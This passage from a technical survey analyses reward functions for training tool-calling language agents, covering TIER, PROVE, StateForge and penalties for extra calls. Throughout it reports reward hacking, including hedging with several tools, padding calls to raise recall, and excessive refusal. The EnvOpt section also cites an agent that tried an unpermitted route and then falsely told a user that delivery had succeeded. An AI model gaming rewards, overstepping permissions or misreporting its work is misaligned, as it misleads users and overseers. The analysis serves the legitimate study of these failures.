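To test the reward, Kulkarni and colleagues built DepthBench, a set of 1,710 questions that require zero to six tool calls. Its 163 hand-written tools always return the same output for the same input. The tools in the test questions never appear in training, and each question comes with distractor tools that take similar arguments. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards, keeping everything else the same, and tested it on 766 held-out questions. The columns give accuracy by the number of calls a question needs.

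| Reward | Overall | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and answer only | 66.15 | 98.04 | 94.38 | 1.25 | 3.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolRL | 67.49 | 92.16 | 90 | 14.74 | 17.33 | 24.44 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER without the schema term | 63.58 | 98.04 | 87.29 | 12.63 | 6.67 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |
| TIER without the execution term | 71.28 | 98.04 | 95.21 | 14.74 | 20 | 22.22 | 0 | 0 |
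| TIER | 98.57 | 98.04 | 99.38 | 97.89 | 100 | 93.33 | 90 | 90 |

Only the full TIER reward taught the model to combine calls reliably. Kulkarni and colleagues' own ablation makes it hard to believe their explanation that the model collapsed under ToolRL because ToolRL penalizes valid alternatives. TIER without the execution term accepts any valid route, yet its results are nearly the same as ToolRL's at every length. The reward for format and answer alone also accepts any route, and did worse. Questions that need two calls also rarely have many alternative solutions, yet the ToolRL model got only 14.74% of them right.

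The execution term may matter because a schema check doesn't test whether the output of one call will be usable as the input of the next. But when the researchers removed the schema term and read the training logs, they found the model habitually doing what response E does, sending most questions to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran and answering incorrectly. This lowered accuracy on one-call questions by about seven points, although accuracy on two-call questions rose.

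Some of the gap between the rewards may come from the training setup. Without training, the model solved none of the questions that needed two or more calls. With three worked examples in the prompt, it solved 72.12% of the two-call questions and 50.25% of the six-call ones. Its overall score of 79.56% was higher than the score for every reward in the table except the full one. The model apparently could chain calls once it had seen the format, so the weaker rewards might have done much better from a different start. Kulkarni and colleagues also report one result per reward, and their training curves show that a model can improve after a long plateau. With standard GRPO and the full reward, the model was stuck from about step 100 to step 350, then improved sharply after step 400.

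The advantage is much smaller on BFCL, where the model trained with TIER scored 68.92%, against 66.30% with the reward for format and answer alone and 64.31% before training. The model trained with ToolRL's reward scored only 37.27%, and 0.81% on items where no tool fits. Something other than the reward probably caused this drop, since Qian and colleagues saw the same reward raise BFCL accuracy in all four of their models, and on DepthBench it left the model able to abstain 92.16% of the time.

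TIER does better on NestFUL, a benchmark of nested calls, where it scores 68.4% against 47.6% for ToolRL. NestFUL counts only calls that run and exactly match a reference, so TIER produced more matches than ToolRL, whose reward was designed to produce them. This is good evidence for TIER's reward, but not for the idea that its benefit comes from freeing the model to solve tasks in other ways.

### Live servers in PROVE

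DepthBench's tools mostly look things up, while PROVE (Abdelaziz and colleagues, June 2026) is built around tools that change things. It has 20 simulated services, including a bank, an email account and a file system, with 343 tools between them. The model's money transfers persist, and a payment fails if the balance is too low. Each attempt runs in its own session, so spending in one doesn't reduce the balance in another.

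The system also uses the services to generate training data. Before a language model writes a user's request, a program looks up which accounts, devices or bookings exist, so that the request refers to real ones. The system then replays each finished conversation from a fresh start and discards it if more than 30% of the calls fail. The final set has 13,517 examples, including 1,122 in which the model should abstain.

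The reward has five parts.

| Part | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether each call names an available tool, has the required arguments with the right types, and runs | 0.5 |
| Coverage | Share of the reference steps completed in a workable order | 0.5 |
| Tool names | Share of the model's calls whose tool appears in the reference | 0.2 |
| Argument values | Share of values that agree with the reference, in calls that match it by tool and argument names | 0.1 |
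| Efficiency | A penalty for surplus calls | 0.15 |

The efficiency term can only subtract, so the maximum is 1.3. Only a third of the validity score depends on running the call, and the other four parts all use the reference. PROVE is therefore a similarity reward with an execution check added, though the check runs in a realistic setting.

Abdelaziz and colleagues trained four models for 350 steps each. The table gives scores, before and after training, on BFCL's multi-turn items, τ²-bench and T-Eval, a benchmark that scores separate skills such as planning and choosing tools.

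| Model | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 → 29.0 | 25.0 → 28.6 | 76.7 → 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 26.9 | 25.8 → 29.3 | 78.8 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 → 16.8 | 15.0 → 21.8 | 66.9 → 73.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 → 33.5 | 24.9 → 31.3 | 73.5 → 77.9 |

Every score rose, but Qwen3-8B's gain of 3.5 points on τ²-bench may be mostly chance, because the model needed such a low learning rate that all the parts of its reward stayed flat throughout training.

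The comparison with imitation is more convincing. Abdelaziz and colleagues also trained each model to copy the same conversations, and reinforcement learning did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Copying lowered the τ²-bench scores of three models, including Qwen3-8B, which fell from 25.8% to 11.5%. But the researchers did not train a model with only the execution check removed, so the results support reinforcement learning with this reward as a whole rather than the execution check in particular.

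The closest test of judging calls by running them is an ablation on Qwen3-4B. Removing the whole validity score lowered results by 5.2 points on BFCL and 3.4 on T-Eval but raised them by 2.1 on τ²-bench. Removing the tool-name score, which involves no execution, lowered results on the same benchmarks by 6.0, 2.4 and 0.8 points, respectively. Removing the score for argument values lowered τ²-bench results by 4.2 points and raised BFCL results by 1.6, although Abdelaziz and colleagues write that this score consistently helped on all three benchmarks.

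### Calls that run and are still wrong

A payment call runs without error whether it pays Ana or a stranger. The table below shows the two rewards for the payment example, assuming that account 4471 exists and that the final answer is wrong whenever the call is wrong. It leaves out PROVE's efficiency term.

| Response | TIER (maximum 1) | PROVE (maximum 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 1 | 1.3 |
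| B (wrong account) | 0.5 | 1.27 |
| C (wrong tool) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D (both tools) | 0.5 or 1 | 1.2 |
| E (weather call) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F (broken off) | 0 | 0 |

Under TIER, the weather forecast and the payment to the wrong account each earn half the maximum reward. D's reward depends on the order of its calls. TIER's tools return only the last call's output in a chain, so a model that requests 50 euros from Ana and then sends her 50 euros produces the expected output and earns the maximum reward.

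Even the answer term can fail on a payment. If the tool's confirmation includes the account number, B's output differs from the expected one, but if the tool returns only "payment sent", B earns the full reward. Checking the final answer works well for questions, where the answer is what the user wanted, but less well for actions, where the output is only a report of what happened.

PROVE uses the reference, so it scores the weather call well below the payment calls, but it scores payment calls almost the same whether their values are right or wrong. A `send_payment` call with every value wrong earns 1.2 out of 1.3 if it runs. In a group with one such call, one exact call and two weather calls, the exact call gets an advantage of +1.13 and the call with every value wrong gets +0.86.

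Live execution catches some wrong values. If account 4471 doesn't exist, the bank returns an error, and B falls from 1.27 to 1.10. A simulated service can therefore detect an account or date that doesn't exist, but it can't detect the mistake that loses money, which is using a real account that belongs to somebody else.

### Checking the final state

A program can judge an agent's calls by what they changed instead of comparing them with reference calls. *StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to update Alice's address. Every call can succeed for an agent that updates Bob's address instead, while an agent that updates Alice's by an unusual route may fail to match the reference. Comparing the records before and after the calls correctly fails the first agent and passes the second.

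They first run a reference solution and store the changes it makes to the records. They then compare these with the changes the model makes, using

R_goal = M / (N + U)

where N is the number of required changes, M is how many of them the model made correctly, and U counts unwanted changes. If the model adds or deletes a whole record, U goes up by the number of fields in it. In their worked example, a task requires two changes, and the model makes one of them and also adds an unrelated record with two fields. It earns 1 / (2 + 2), or 0.25. R_goal reaches 1 only if the model makes all the required changes and no others. It supplies 90% of the final reward, and a format term supplies the rest.

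Suppose the simulated bank stores a balance for each account and keeps each payment request as a record with three fields. The reference payment changes two balances, the user's and Ana's. A earns 1. C and E make neither change and get only the 0.1 for format. D makes both changes but also adds a request, so its R_goal is 2 / (2 + 3) and its total is 0.46. This scoring therefore penalizes hedging between tools, which earns a lot elsewhere. It also penalizes paying both accounts, which leaves the user's balance wrong and earns 0.4.

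B also earns 0.4 because it gets one of the two balances right, as 50 euros did leave the user's account. Giving credit for each change separately brings back partial credit, and here it rewards the half of the transaction that hurts the user. A designer could avoid this by scoring a transfer as a single change.

Fei and colleagues generated 544 environments and 1,697 tasks, with an average of 69 calls each, and trained Qwen3.5 models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with this reward. The second stage raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on τ²-bench from 85.33% to 91.17%, and the 9-billion-parameter model's from 90.57% to 91.74%. It added less than a point to either model's score on BFCL's multi-turn items and on a shopping benchmark. They did not compare the reward with any other.

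Xu and colleagues disagree that the final state is enough. Their reward is a weighted mix of similarity to a reference sequence and agreement with the final state, minus a penalty for length. On BFCL, equal weights gave the best accuracy (41.38%), and either score alone did worse. BFCL probably favours a mixture, since its multi-turn items check lookups as well as the final state. A reward for the final state doesn't measure lookups, because reading a record leaves the state unchanged.

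### What the final state leaves out

A final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In one of Fei and colleagues' tasks, the user wants the agent to remove a hotel's Wi-Fi listing and then restore it. Doing both leaves the listing as it was, so an agent that did neither would score the same on that part.

In *EnvOpt*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected failures of this kind from checkers that a coding agent had written. In one task, the model had to deliver some audio clips by an approved route. In two attempts, it first tried a route it had no permission to use, and the tool rejected the call. The model admitted the error in one attempt but told the user in the other that the clips had arrived. It later delivered the clips properly in both attempts and got full reward each time, because the checker did not examine the conversation. Another checker gave a reward of 0.2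 for making no calls at all, because the records already contained a document that it counted as progress. A third checker allowed an unwanted extra archive of some files. To fix that checker, the coding agent had to compare the whole file system with the expected one and also check the list of actions.

Procedural violations can be common even in successful conversations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had earned a perfect τ²-bench score, and found that the agent had broken at least one procedural rule in 48 of them (83%). This figure overstates the problem, because most of the violations across all 140 of the model's conversations, successful or not, consisted of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which rarely affects anybody. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for more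 serious cases, such as an agent that reaches the right result but breaks company policy or tells the user something it had no evidence for.

For payments, checking the final state often misses whether the user gave permission. An agent that sends Ana 50 euros before the user confirms leaves the same balances as one that waits. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that matching the expected state does not show that an action was authorized.

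### What running calls costs

All-or-nothing checks of the final result give a sparse signal. TIER's model scored 1.25% on two-call questions when it was rewarded for format and answer alone. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, only 21.4% of the tasks that an unaided coding agent wrote produced different rewards within a group. The rest taught the model nothing, in some cases because they were too easy rather than too hard. With more feedback about which tasks had worked, the agent raised the share that produced different rewards to 58.5%.

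The environments are also hard to build. Xu and colleagues compare three options. Real services behave realistically, but they cost money, and network delays can make training unstable. A language model can imitate a service cheaply, but it invents results. Simulated services written in code avoid these problems, but developers have to write and test them. Most existing training data comes without any of these environments. When Kulkarni and colleagues wanted to train on xLAM and ToolACE, they had no working tools to run, so they built stand-ins. These repeated the arguments back and compared the required ones with the reference values, so a reward meant to replace reference calls still depended on them.

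Calls with side effects need to be run in a simulation. TIER samples eight responses per prompt and runs all of them. In a real banking system, that could mean eight payments to Ana for every training example. Kulkarni and colleagues state that their method assumes running calls is safe, repeatable and uses few resources.

Some tasks have no single end state to check. Fei and colleagues exclude tasks that make no net change to the records, which rules out every request for information, and leave tasks with several acceptable outcomes to future work. Even when only one outcome is right, comparing records can be as rigid as comparing calls. Their program gives credit for a new record only if all its contents match, apart from automatically assigned identifiers. If the task is to send Ana a message, a good message worded differently from the expected one would earn no credit for that record.

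*Anchor* (2026) avoids the need for a single correct state by checking business plans against rules. A program examines the final records of a company's planning software and computes the percentage of constraints that the plan satisfies (c), a score for how good the plan is (o) and the percentage of checks on documentation and isolation that it passes (h). Certain serious failures set the reward to 0. Otherwise it is

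R = 0.25c if any constraint fails, and 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h if none does

A plan that meets 19 of 20 constraints gets 23.75 points out of 100, however good it is otherwise, and any plan that meets all 20 gets at least 25. This again applies gating, but to results instead of calls. It suits problems like purchasing or scheduling, where a developer can write down what makes a plan acceptable without knowing the best one. Writing those rules for a polite reply to a customer would be much harder.

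## Penalties for extra, missing and unneeded calls

Designers have to decide how much to penalize extra calls, whether the scoring program compares calls with a reference or runs them. Without a penalty, a model can raise its reward by calling more tools. If the penalty is too large, the model may stop before it has finished the task. Some requests need no calls at all, and the reward should also favor making none in those cases.

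### Rewarding recall alone

The clearest experiment is in *One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to answer chemistry questions with tools that look up compounds and calculate quantities such as molar mass. Each question needs two to six calls, 3.15 on average, and later calls often depend on earlier results. For example, to find a compound's molecular weight, the model first looks up the compound's identifier in a database and then passes it to a second tool. The model makes one call at a time, reads the result, and should finish with a written answer.

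To compare four rewards, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 100 steps. They skipped imitation training so that only the reward would shape the model's behavior. One reward measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made with the right tool and arguments. The other three used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the model's own calls that match the reference. These are the results on 200 test questions.

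| Reward | Calls per question | Calls that reuse a tool | Questions left unanswered | F1 for arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of calls | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% | 27.17 |
| F1 of tool names | 3.13 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 83.22 |
| F1 of calls with arguments | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 84.26 |
| F1 of tool names, plus returned values in the answer | 3.16 | 3.9% | 0.0% | 82.71 |

The model trained on recall made nearly six times as many calls as it needed. Its average exceeded the stated limit of 16 calls, and the paper doesn't explain why. Because the model almost never gave an answer, it can have solved at most 3% of the questions, whereas the untrained model solved 54% and the model trained on the F1 of its calls solved 60%. More detailed scores for these three models show what training on recall improved.

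| Model | Tool precision | Tool recall | Argument precision | Argument recall | Result precision | Result recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 85.09 | 86.17 | 75.98 | 76.40 | 76.45 | 77.42 |
| Recall of calls | 19.70 | 98.25 | 16.13 | 85.96 | 17.88 | 89.19 |
| F1 of calls with arguments | 94.33 | 89.98 | 85.86 | 82.72 | 88.67 | 84.58 |

Under the recall reward, an extra call never lowers the score and occasionally raises it by matching a step the model had missed, so training pushes only toward more calls. The recall reward also ignores the final answer, but so do the first two F1 rewards, and the models trained with those always finished. Extra calls lowered their reward, so training favored stopping.

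The reward based on tool names compares sets of names, so it doesn't penalize repeated calls to the same tool. The model trained with this reward didn't exploit the loophole. It reused tools less than the other models did, presumably because repeated calls didn't increase the reward either. In the reward that also checked the answer, the check helped little. It required each returned value to appear exactly, and only 57% of the numbers did, although 92% were within 1% of the right value.

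Dariani and colleagues conclude that a precision term is enough to prevent this kind of reward hacking. The contrast between the rewards is too large to be likely due to chance, even with one model and apparently one run per reward. They did not test the recall reward on a model that had already learned by imitation to make few calls. Such a model might have drifted more slowly. A reward that stops a model from making eighteen calls may also still give it credit for making two when one would be enough.

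### What an extra call costs

Suppose a response contains n calls, the reference contains g, and m of them match. The F1 score is then

F1 = 2m / (n + g)

If the model adds a call that has a chance q of matching another reference call, its expected score rises when 2(m + q) / (n + g + 1) is greater than 2m / (n + g). That simplifies to

q > m / (n + g)

which is half the current F1 score. A model that has made four calls and matched three of the four in the reference has an F1 of 0.75, so a further call needs a 37.5% chance of matching. If it has matched only one, a 12.5% chance is enough, and if it has matched none, any chance will do. An F1 reward therefore gives a model the most reason to hedge on the questions it finds hardest.

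In the payment example, calling both payment tools (response D) gives an F1 of 2/3. A single guess scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, so calling both has the higher expected score unless the model is at least two-thirds sure which tool the user wants.

Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, charge more. Their reward gives 0.125 for valid JSON, up to 0.375 for tool names and up to 0.5 for arguments. If the response contains more calls than the reference, the program multiplies the credit for names and arguments by g/n. For calls that are either exactly right or wrong, this turns the credit into

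0.875 · m / n

so the model is paid according to its precision. A further call now raises the reward only if q > m/n, which is 75% in the case with three matches in four calls. D earns 0.125 + 0.875/2, or 0.5625. A guess at even odds averages exactly the same, and as soon as the model leans toward one tool, calling that tool alone earns more.

The scaling factor doesn't apply to the 0.125 for valid JSON, so fifty calls for a weather forecast earn as much as one. It also doesn't penalize a wrong call if the response is no longer than the reference.

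Paprunia and colleagues tried milder penalties before settling on this reward. They report that under those penalties, models added calls to hedge, because redundant calls still earned a little reward, and made up argument values when unsure. This is as expected from the arithmetic, but they give no figures for it. Their final reward raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 xLAM examples from 6.1% to 71.1%. Without a second model trained under a milder penalty, it isn't possible to tell how much of that gain came from the scaling factor.

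### A budget for extra calls

A strict penalty has a drawback, since some calls that are missing from the reference are useful. An assistant may reasonably check the user's balance before sending money. Abdelaziz and colleagues therefore gave their PROVE reward a budget that grows with the task. A request with g reference calls has a budget of

B = g + ⌈0.5g⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Calls within the budget are free, and the penalty for going over it is

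0.15 · 0.5 · max(0, n − B) / B

With four reference calls, the budget is six. A response with twelve calls is six over, which reduces the reward by 0.075, or 0.0125 per extra call. Completing one more of the four reference steps adds 0.5/4, or 0.125. The model can therefore make twice as many calls as the budget allows to complete one missing step and still gain 0.05. Considering only these two terms, a call over the budget raises the expected reward whenever it has more than a 10% chance of completing a step.

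PROVE's score for tool names adds a second penalty when extra calls use tools that don't appear in the reference. Suppose the model has completed three steps with three calls, then makes nine more, one of which completes the fourth step. If the other eight use tools from the reference, the model gains 0.125 and loses 0.075. If they use other tools, the share of its calls with a suitable name also falls from 1 to 4/12, so it loses another 0.133 and its total reward drops. The reward therefore discourages trying one tool after another much more than repeating the right ones.

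For a single payment, the budget is two calls, so the efficiency term doesn't penalize D. The table compares the rules, first for a model that has matched three of four reference calls in four attempts and then for the two payment tools.

| Rule | An extra call pays when its chance of matching exceeds | One payment call beats calling both tools when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | never |
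| F1 | 37.5% | 67% |
| Scaling factor | 75% | 50% |
| PROVE | 0% for two more calls, then 10% | 87.5% |

The first PROVE entry leaves out the score for tool names, and the second includes it. None of these penalties is neutral. F1 and PROVE prevent the model from making very large numbers of calls but still reward a second guess, and PROVE does so even when the model is fairly confident in its first.

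The experiments are less clear than the formulas. Abdelaziz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with three versions of the reward: the full reward, one without the efficiency penalty, and one with a flat budget equal to the number of reference calls.

| Version | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
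| Flat budget | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the flat budget did worse than no penalty. It probably taught the model to skip lookups, which a customer-service agent often needs and which BFCL's multi-turn items don't punish. If so, a badly chosen penalty does more harm than the surplus calls it prevents. Flattening the budget lowered scores by about nine points across the three benchmarks, while removing the penalty altogether lowered them by 5.7. The paper describes the nine-point drop as the effect of removing the adaptive penalty, but it comes from flattening the budget.

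These differences may not be reliable. When the researchers had a different language model write the training conversations, the same 4B model's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, and they describe that test's results as within noise. By that standard, the flat budget's 6.6-point loss on BFCL could be noise too. They also don't report how many calls each version made, which the penalty should affect most directly. However, during training with the full reward, the penalty shrank toward zero in three of the four models.

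### Models that call too little

A model can also avoid a penalty by leaving out calls it needs. *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior under a reward with no explicit penalty. The researchers trained a small model to score each search that another model made while answering a question. A larger model provided the training labels, marking a search as good only if it was both necessary and well written. The researchers added the small model's scores to the reward for a correct final answer.

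The problem came from how GRPO turns the scores into advantages. The first version compared each search's score with the mean for all searches in the group. Later searches tend to score lower because errors accumulate. Suppose first searches average 0.9 and second searches 0.6. If each response contains one of each, the mean is 0.75, so a typical second search gets a negative advantage even though its score is positive. A response that stops after one search avoids that negative advantage. The second version compared first searches only with first searches, second with second, and so on. A second search that scores 0.7 is then above the 0.6 average for second searches, so training reinforces it.

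Models trained with the pooled comparison averaged 2.36 searches per question and 41.18% accuracy, compared with 2.72 searches and 42.47% for the separate comparison. Ma and colleagues call this reward hacking. The term seems a little strong, because some of the missing searches were probably unnecessary. The largest reductions came on questions that need only one fact. On Natural Questions, a set of real queries to a search engine, the average fell from 2.59 searches to 1.99. On MuSiQue, where a model has to combine several facts, it fell from 3.19 to 3.01.

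The opposite problem appeared in the same study when a search earned reward for being well written, whether or not the question required it. The model made 3.96 searches per question, and the average stayed between 3.93 and 3.99 on all seven sets of questions, easy or hard, which suggests that it was searching to earn the reward. Its accuracy was 31.07%, compared with 32.29% and 2.82 searches per question when searches were rewarded only for being necessary. Rewarding searches that were both necessary and well written gave 34.93% accuracy with 2.75 searches. A reward for the final answer alone gave 32.75%, so rewarding either quality by itself led to lower accuracy than not scoring the searches.

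In *Learning When to Use Tools*, a Stanford student project, Srinivasan produced both failures in an artificial setting where the value of every call is known. The agent is a network with about 6,000 parameters, far smaller than any language model, and it chooses between thinking, calculating, looking up a fact and answering. Without a tool it answers 90% of easy tasks correctly, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. The right tools raise each figure to about 100%. A third of the tasks need two tools and the rest need one. The agent gains 1 for a correct answer and loses 0.01 per step plus a fixed amount per call.

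| Price per call | Accuracy | Calls on easy tasks | Calls on medium tasks | Calls on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 0.10 | 97.5% | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.30 | 92.5% | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| 0.50 | 72.7% | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tool call is worthwhile when it improves the chance of a correct answer by more than the penalty for making it. With a penalty of 0.30 per call, one call is worthwhile on a medium task, where it adds 0.50, but two calls are not, because their penalties total 0.60. An agent that gave up on the two-tool tasks and kept the others would average about 0.7 calls, which matches the observed average. The agent also gave up on hard tasks when the penalty was 0.50. A fixed penalty per call therefore makes the agent first abandon the tasks that need the most calls, a problem that a budget scaled to the task should avoid.

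Srinivasan finds that a penalty of 0.10 per call works best. This is largely because the evaluation metric also subtracts 0.1 for every call. A designer with cheaper or more dangerous tools would want a different penalty.

A third reward replaced the call penalty with a bonus of 0.1 for each call to a suitable tool. The agent learned to repeat such calls, making 8.1 per task when about one was enough. Each repeat earned 0.09 after the step penalty of 0.01, although it produced no new information. Accuracy stayed at 98%, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

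### When guessing beats making no call

Sometimes no tool fits, or the user has left out information, and the model should reply in words. Let p be the chance that the call it has in mind is right, and suppose that otherwise the right response is to make no call. Guessing has the higher expected reward when

p · a + (1 − p) · w > p · d + (1 − p) · c

Here a is the reward for a correct call, w for an unneeded call, d for making no call when the task needed one, and c for correctly making none. Rearranging gives

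p > (c − w) / ((c − w) + (a − d))

An all-or-nothing reward that gives 1 for either correct choice has a threshold of 50%. PROVE gives 1.3 for an exact call, 1 for correct abstention and 0 for the wrong choice between them, so its threshold is 1/2.3, or 43%. ToolRL's threshold is 50%, assuming that its program gives the full reward for correct abstention.

If the training data contain no requests of the second kind, the model never receives c. It should then guess however unlikely it is to be right, because a wrong call earns at least as much as no call. The reward of Paprunia and colleagues would favour guessing even if the data included such requests, because a valid but pointless call earns 0.125, while an empty response or any text outside the JSON, including a question to the user, earns 0.

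Partial credit favours making a call even more when the model can't get the call exactly right. Suppose the model will get the account number wrong and isn't sure whether the reference is a payment or a question asking for the number. Under ToolRL, the wrong payment earns 2.8 if the reference is a payment and −3 if it is a question. Asking earns −3 in the first case and 4 in the second. Paying therefore has the higher expected reward once the chance that the reference is a payment exceeds 7/12.8, or about 55%. Under ToolRL's coarse version, which gives a wrong payment only its format point, the threshold is 87.5%. A reward that gave no credit for a wrong payment would never favour it. This calculation supports the critics and predicts that models trained with partial credit will make more unneeded calls.

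### Abstention in the ToolRL models

The ToolRL results do not support this prediction. BFCL's irrelevance-detection score measures how often the model makes no call when no suitable tool is available. ToolRL reports this score for every version of its reward.

| Reward | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.49 | 56.01 | 66.07 |
| Original | 56.44 | 84.85 | 62.23 |
| Format and similarity with equal maximums | 16.44 | 78.07 | 59.56 |
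| Coarse | 12.24 | 77.80 | 61.92 |

After training with partial credit, the 1.5B model's score on items where no tool fits fell from 82.49% to 56.44%. The untrained model's score overstates how well it recognized these items, because it seldom made calls. On items where a tool does fit, it made a call only 44.44% of the time, against 100% after training.

Comparing the trained versions is fairer, and it suggests that partial credit did not destroy abstention, because the coarse reward preserved it no better. The 1.5B model trained with the coarse reward abstained correctly on only 12.24% of items, less than a quarter of its score with the original reward. The coarse reward also did worse on the 3B Qwen model and made no real difference to Llama. Training with the original reward improved irrelevance detection in two of the four models, including a 7B model that rose from 62.66% to 76.68%.

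Models can also lose the ability to abstain when training involves no partial credit. The 3B Qwen model fell to 8.11% after imitating 400 worked examples, with no reward involved. The 1.5B model scored 18.09% when Qian and colleagues kept the original reward but replaced GRPO with PPO, an older related algorithm.

The format term is a more likely cause, because it scores even a pointless call higher than a reply in words whenever the reference is a call. Suppose the user wants to pay Ana and the group contains one payment to the wrong account (B), two weather calls and one reply in words. Under the original reward, these score 2.8, −2, −2 and −3. The advantages under the three rewards are as follows.

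| Reward | Wrong account | Each weather call | Reply in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1.70 | −0.42 | −0.86 |
| Equal maximums | +1.56 | −0.16 | −1.23 |
| Coarse | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Under the coarse reward, the four responses differ only in format, so the update makes all three calls more likely, even irrelevant ones, and the reply less likely. The original reward gives response B enough credit that the weather calls score poorly by comparison. As the penalty on the reply increases from row to row, the 1.5B model's irrelevance score falls. Partial credit for substance may therefore help the model keep abstaining from unneeded calls, because it stops format credit from dominating the update.

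The result for the gradual schedule doesn't fit this explanation. That schedule starts by giving format as much weight as similarity, yet the 1.5B model scored 57.20% with it, slightly higher than with the original reward. There is only one figure per setting, so the explanation is only a reasonable guess. Testing a version of ToolRL with no format term would help check it.

Once a model has stopped abstaining from tool calls, it is hard to train it to abstain again. If it abstains in 5% of its responses to requests that no tool fits, 81% of groups of four responses contain no abstention to reinforce.

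### Rewarding abstention directly

Designers can add training examples whose reference answer contains no call. Qian and colleagues write that their training included no examples meant to teach the model to reject irrelevant tools, although some of the ToolACE conversations called for a plain reply. About 8% of the examples that Abdelaziz and colleagues used need no call. In another 1,500 conversations, a tool is missing, so the model has to ask or explain.

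A model can also exploit a reward for abstention by refusing whenever a request looks difficult. A designer might accidentally encourage this by setting the reward too high. Under the inequality, if PROVE gave a reward of 3 instead of 1 for correct abstention, the threshold for making a call would rise from 43% to 70%, and the model would earn more reward on average by refusing many requests it could probably handle.

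GRPO reduces the effect of setting the reward for abstaining too high. If the responses to a request earn 3 for abstaining and 0 otherwise, their advantages are the same as with rewards of 1 and 0, so the mix of training examples matters more than the size of the reward. If a model can't distinguish requests that need a call from those that don't, and its calls are exact whenever one is needed, it learns whichever of calling or abstaining is right more often. Filling a dataset with impossible requests that look like ordinary ones would therefore teach such a model to refuse ordinary ones.

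Abdelaziz and colleagues did not test whether PROVE's models refuse too often. Qwen3-4B's score on the BFCL conversations with a missing function rose from 14.0% to 29.0%, but this may not reflect better abstention. BFCL skips the turn on which the model should ask, so the gain could come from the rest of the conversation.

Detecting excessive refusal requires two scores, one for requests that need a call and one for requests that don't. ToolRL reports both. The 3B Qwen model trained with the gradual schedule had the best irrelevance score, 88.82%, but it made a call on only 77.78% of the items where a tool fit, compared with 88.24% under the original reward. The model may be refusing too often, but the percentages imply that there were only 17 or 18 such items, so the difference is one or two calls.

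## What has been observed in trained models

In some training runs, one part of the reward rose while correct behaviour fell, which is direct evidence that models learn to collect partial credit without behaving correctly. Few of these runs involve tool calls. Other findings are less directly relevant. Capable agents sometimes cheat the programs that grade them, and models also make well-formed but wrong calls for reasons unrelated to the reward.

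### A format reward that destroyed accuracy

The clearest measured case comes from a small open experiment in 2026. The experimenter used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school math word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The prompt asked the model to work step by step and put its final answer between two tags. One run rewarded only the tags, another rewarded only accuracy, and a third gave accuracy a weight of 0.7 and the tags a weight of 0.3. Every 20 training steps, the experimenter measured accuracy and tag use on 50 held-out problems.

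| Reward | Format, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Accuracy only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| Both | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

The scores are consistent with a test of 50 problems with eight responses each, so the format-only model fell from 91 correct responses out of 400 to 10. Each reward had only one run. The untrained model's accuracy differs by 12 responses between the first row and the others, which gives some idea of the noise. The format-only model's drop of 81 responses is far larger than that difference.

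Accuracy had already fallen to 0.060 by step 20, while use of the required format was rising fastest. This doesn't fit well with the experimenter's suggestion that the advantages shrank to almost nothing once nearly every response had the tags, leaving no signal to maintain accuracy. Perhaps the model stopped working through the problems, because a short response is less likely to hit the 512-token limit before the closing tag.

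Published rewards for tool calls don't score format alone, but the ToolRL reward acts like a format-only reward on any prompt where the responses differ only in format, such as when three responses make the same weather call and the fourth is a broken version of it. The experiment shows how much damage such updates might do if nothing counteracted them. The run with both rewards is closer to normal practice, and its results support the case for composite rewards. Format compliance more than doubled, and accuracy ended within four responses in 400 of the accuracy-only run.

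A further run gave credit for a right answer only if it stood between the tags. This gating kept wrong answers from receiving any reward, but most of the increase in reward, from 0.100 to 0.270, still came from formatting. The share of responses with correct tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%, while the share of those responses with a right answer rose only from 24% to 30%. On 50 test problems, a language model judged 24 of the trained model's most probable answers correct, against 23 for the untrained model.

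### The few comparable runs on tool calls

Papers on tool calling usually report benchmark scores, and few show how each part of the reward changed alongside correct behaviour. The nearest matches to the mathematics result are ToolRL's length reward, which made both Qwen models less accurate, and the recall reward in the chemistry experiment, which led to far too many calls. But both rewards encouraged quantity, and neither result shows a model learning to produce calls that resemble the reference without being correct.

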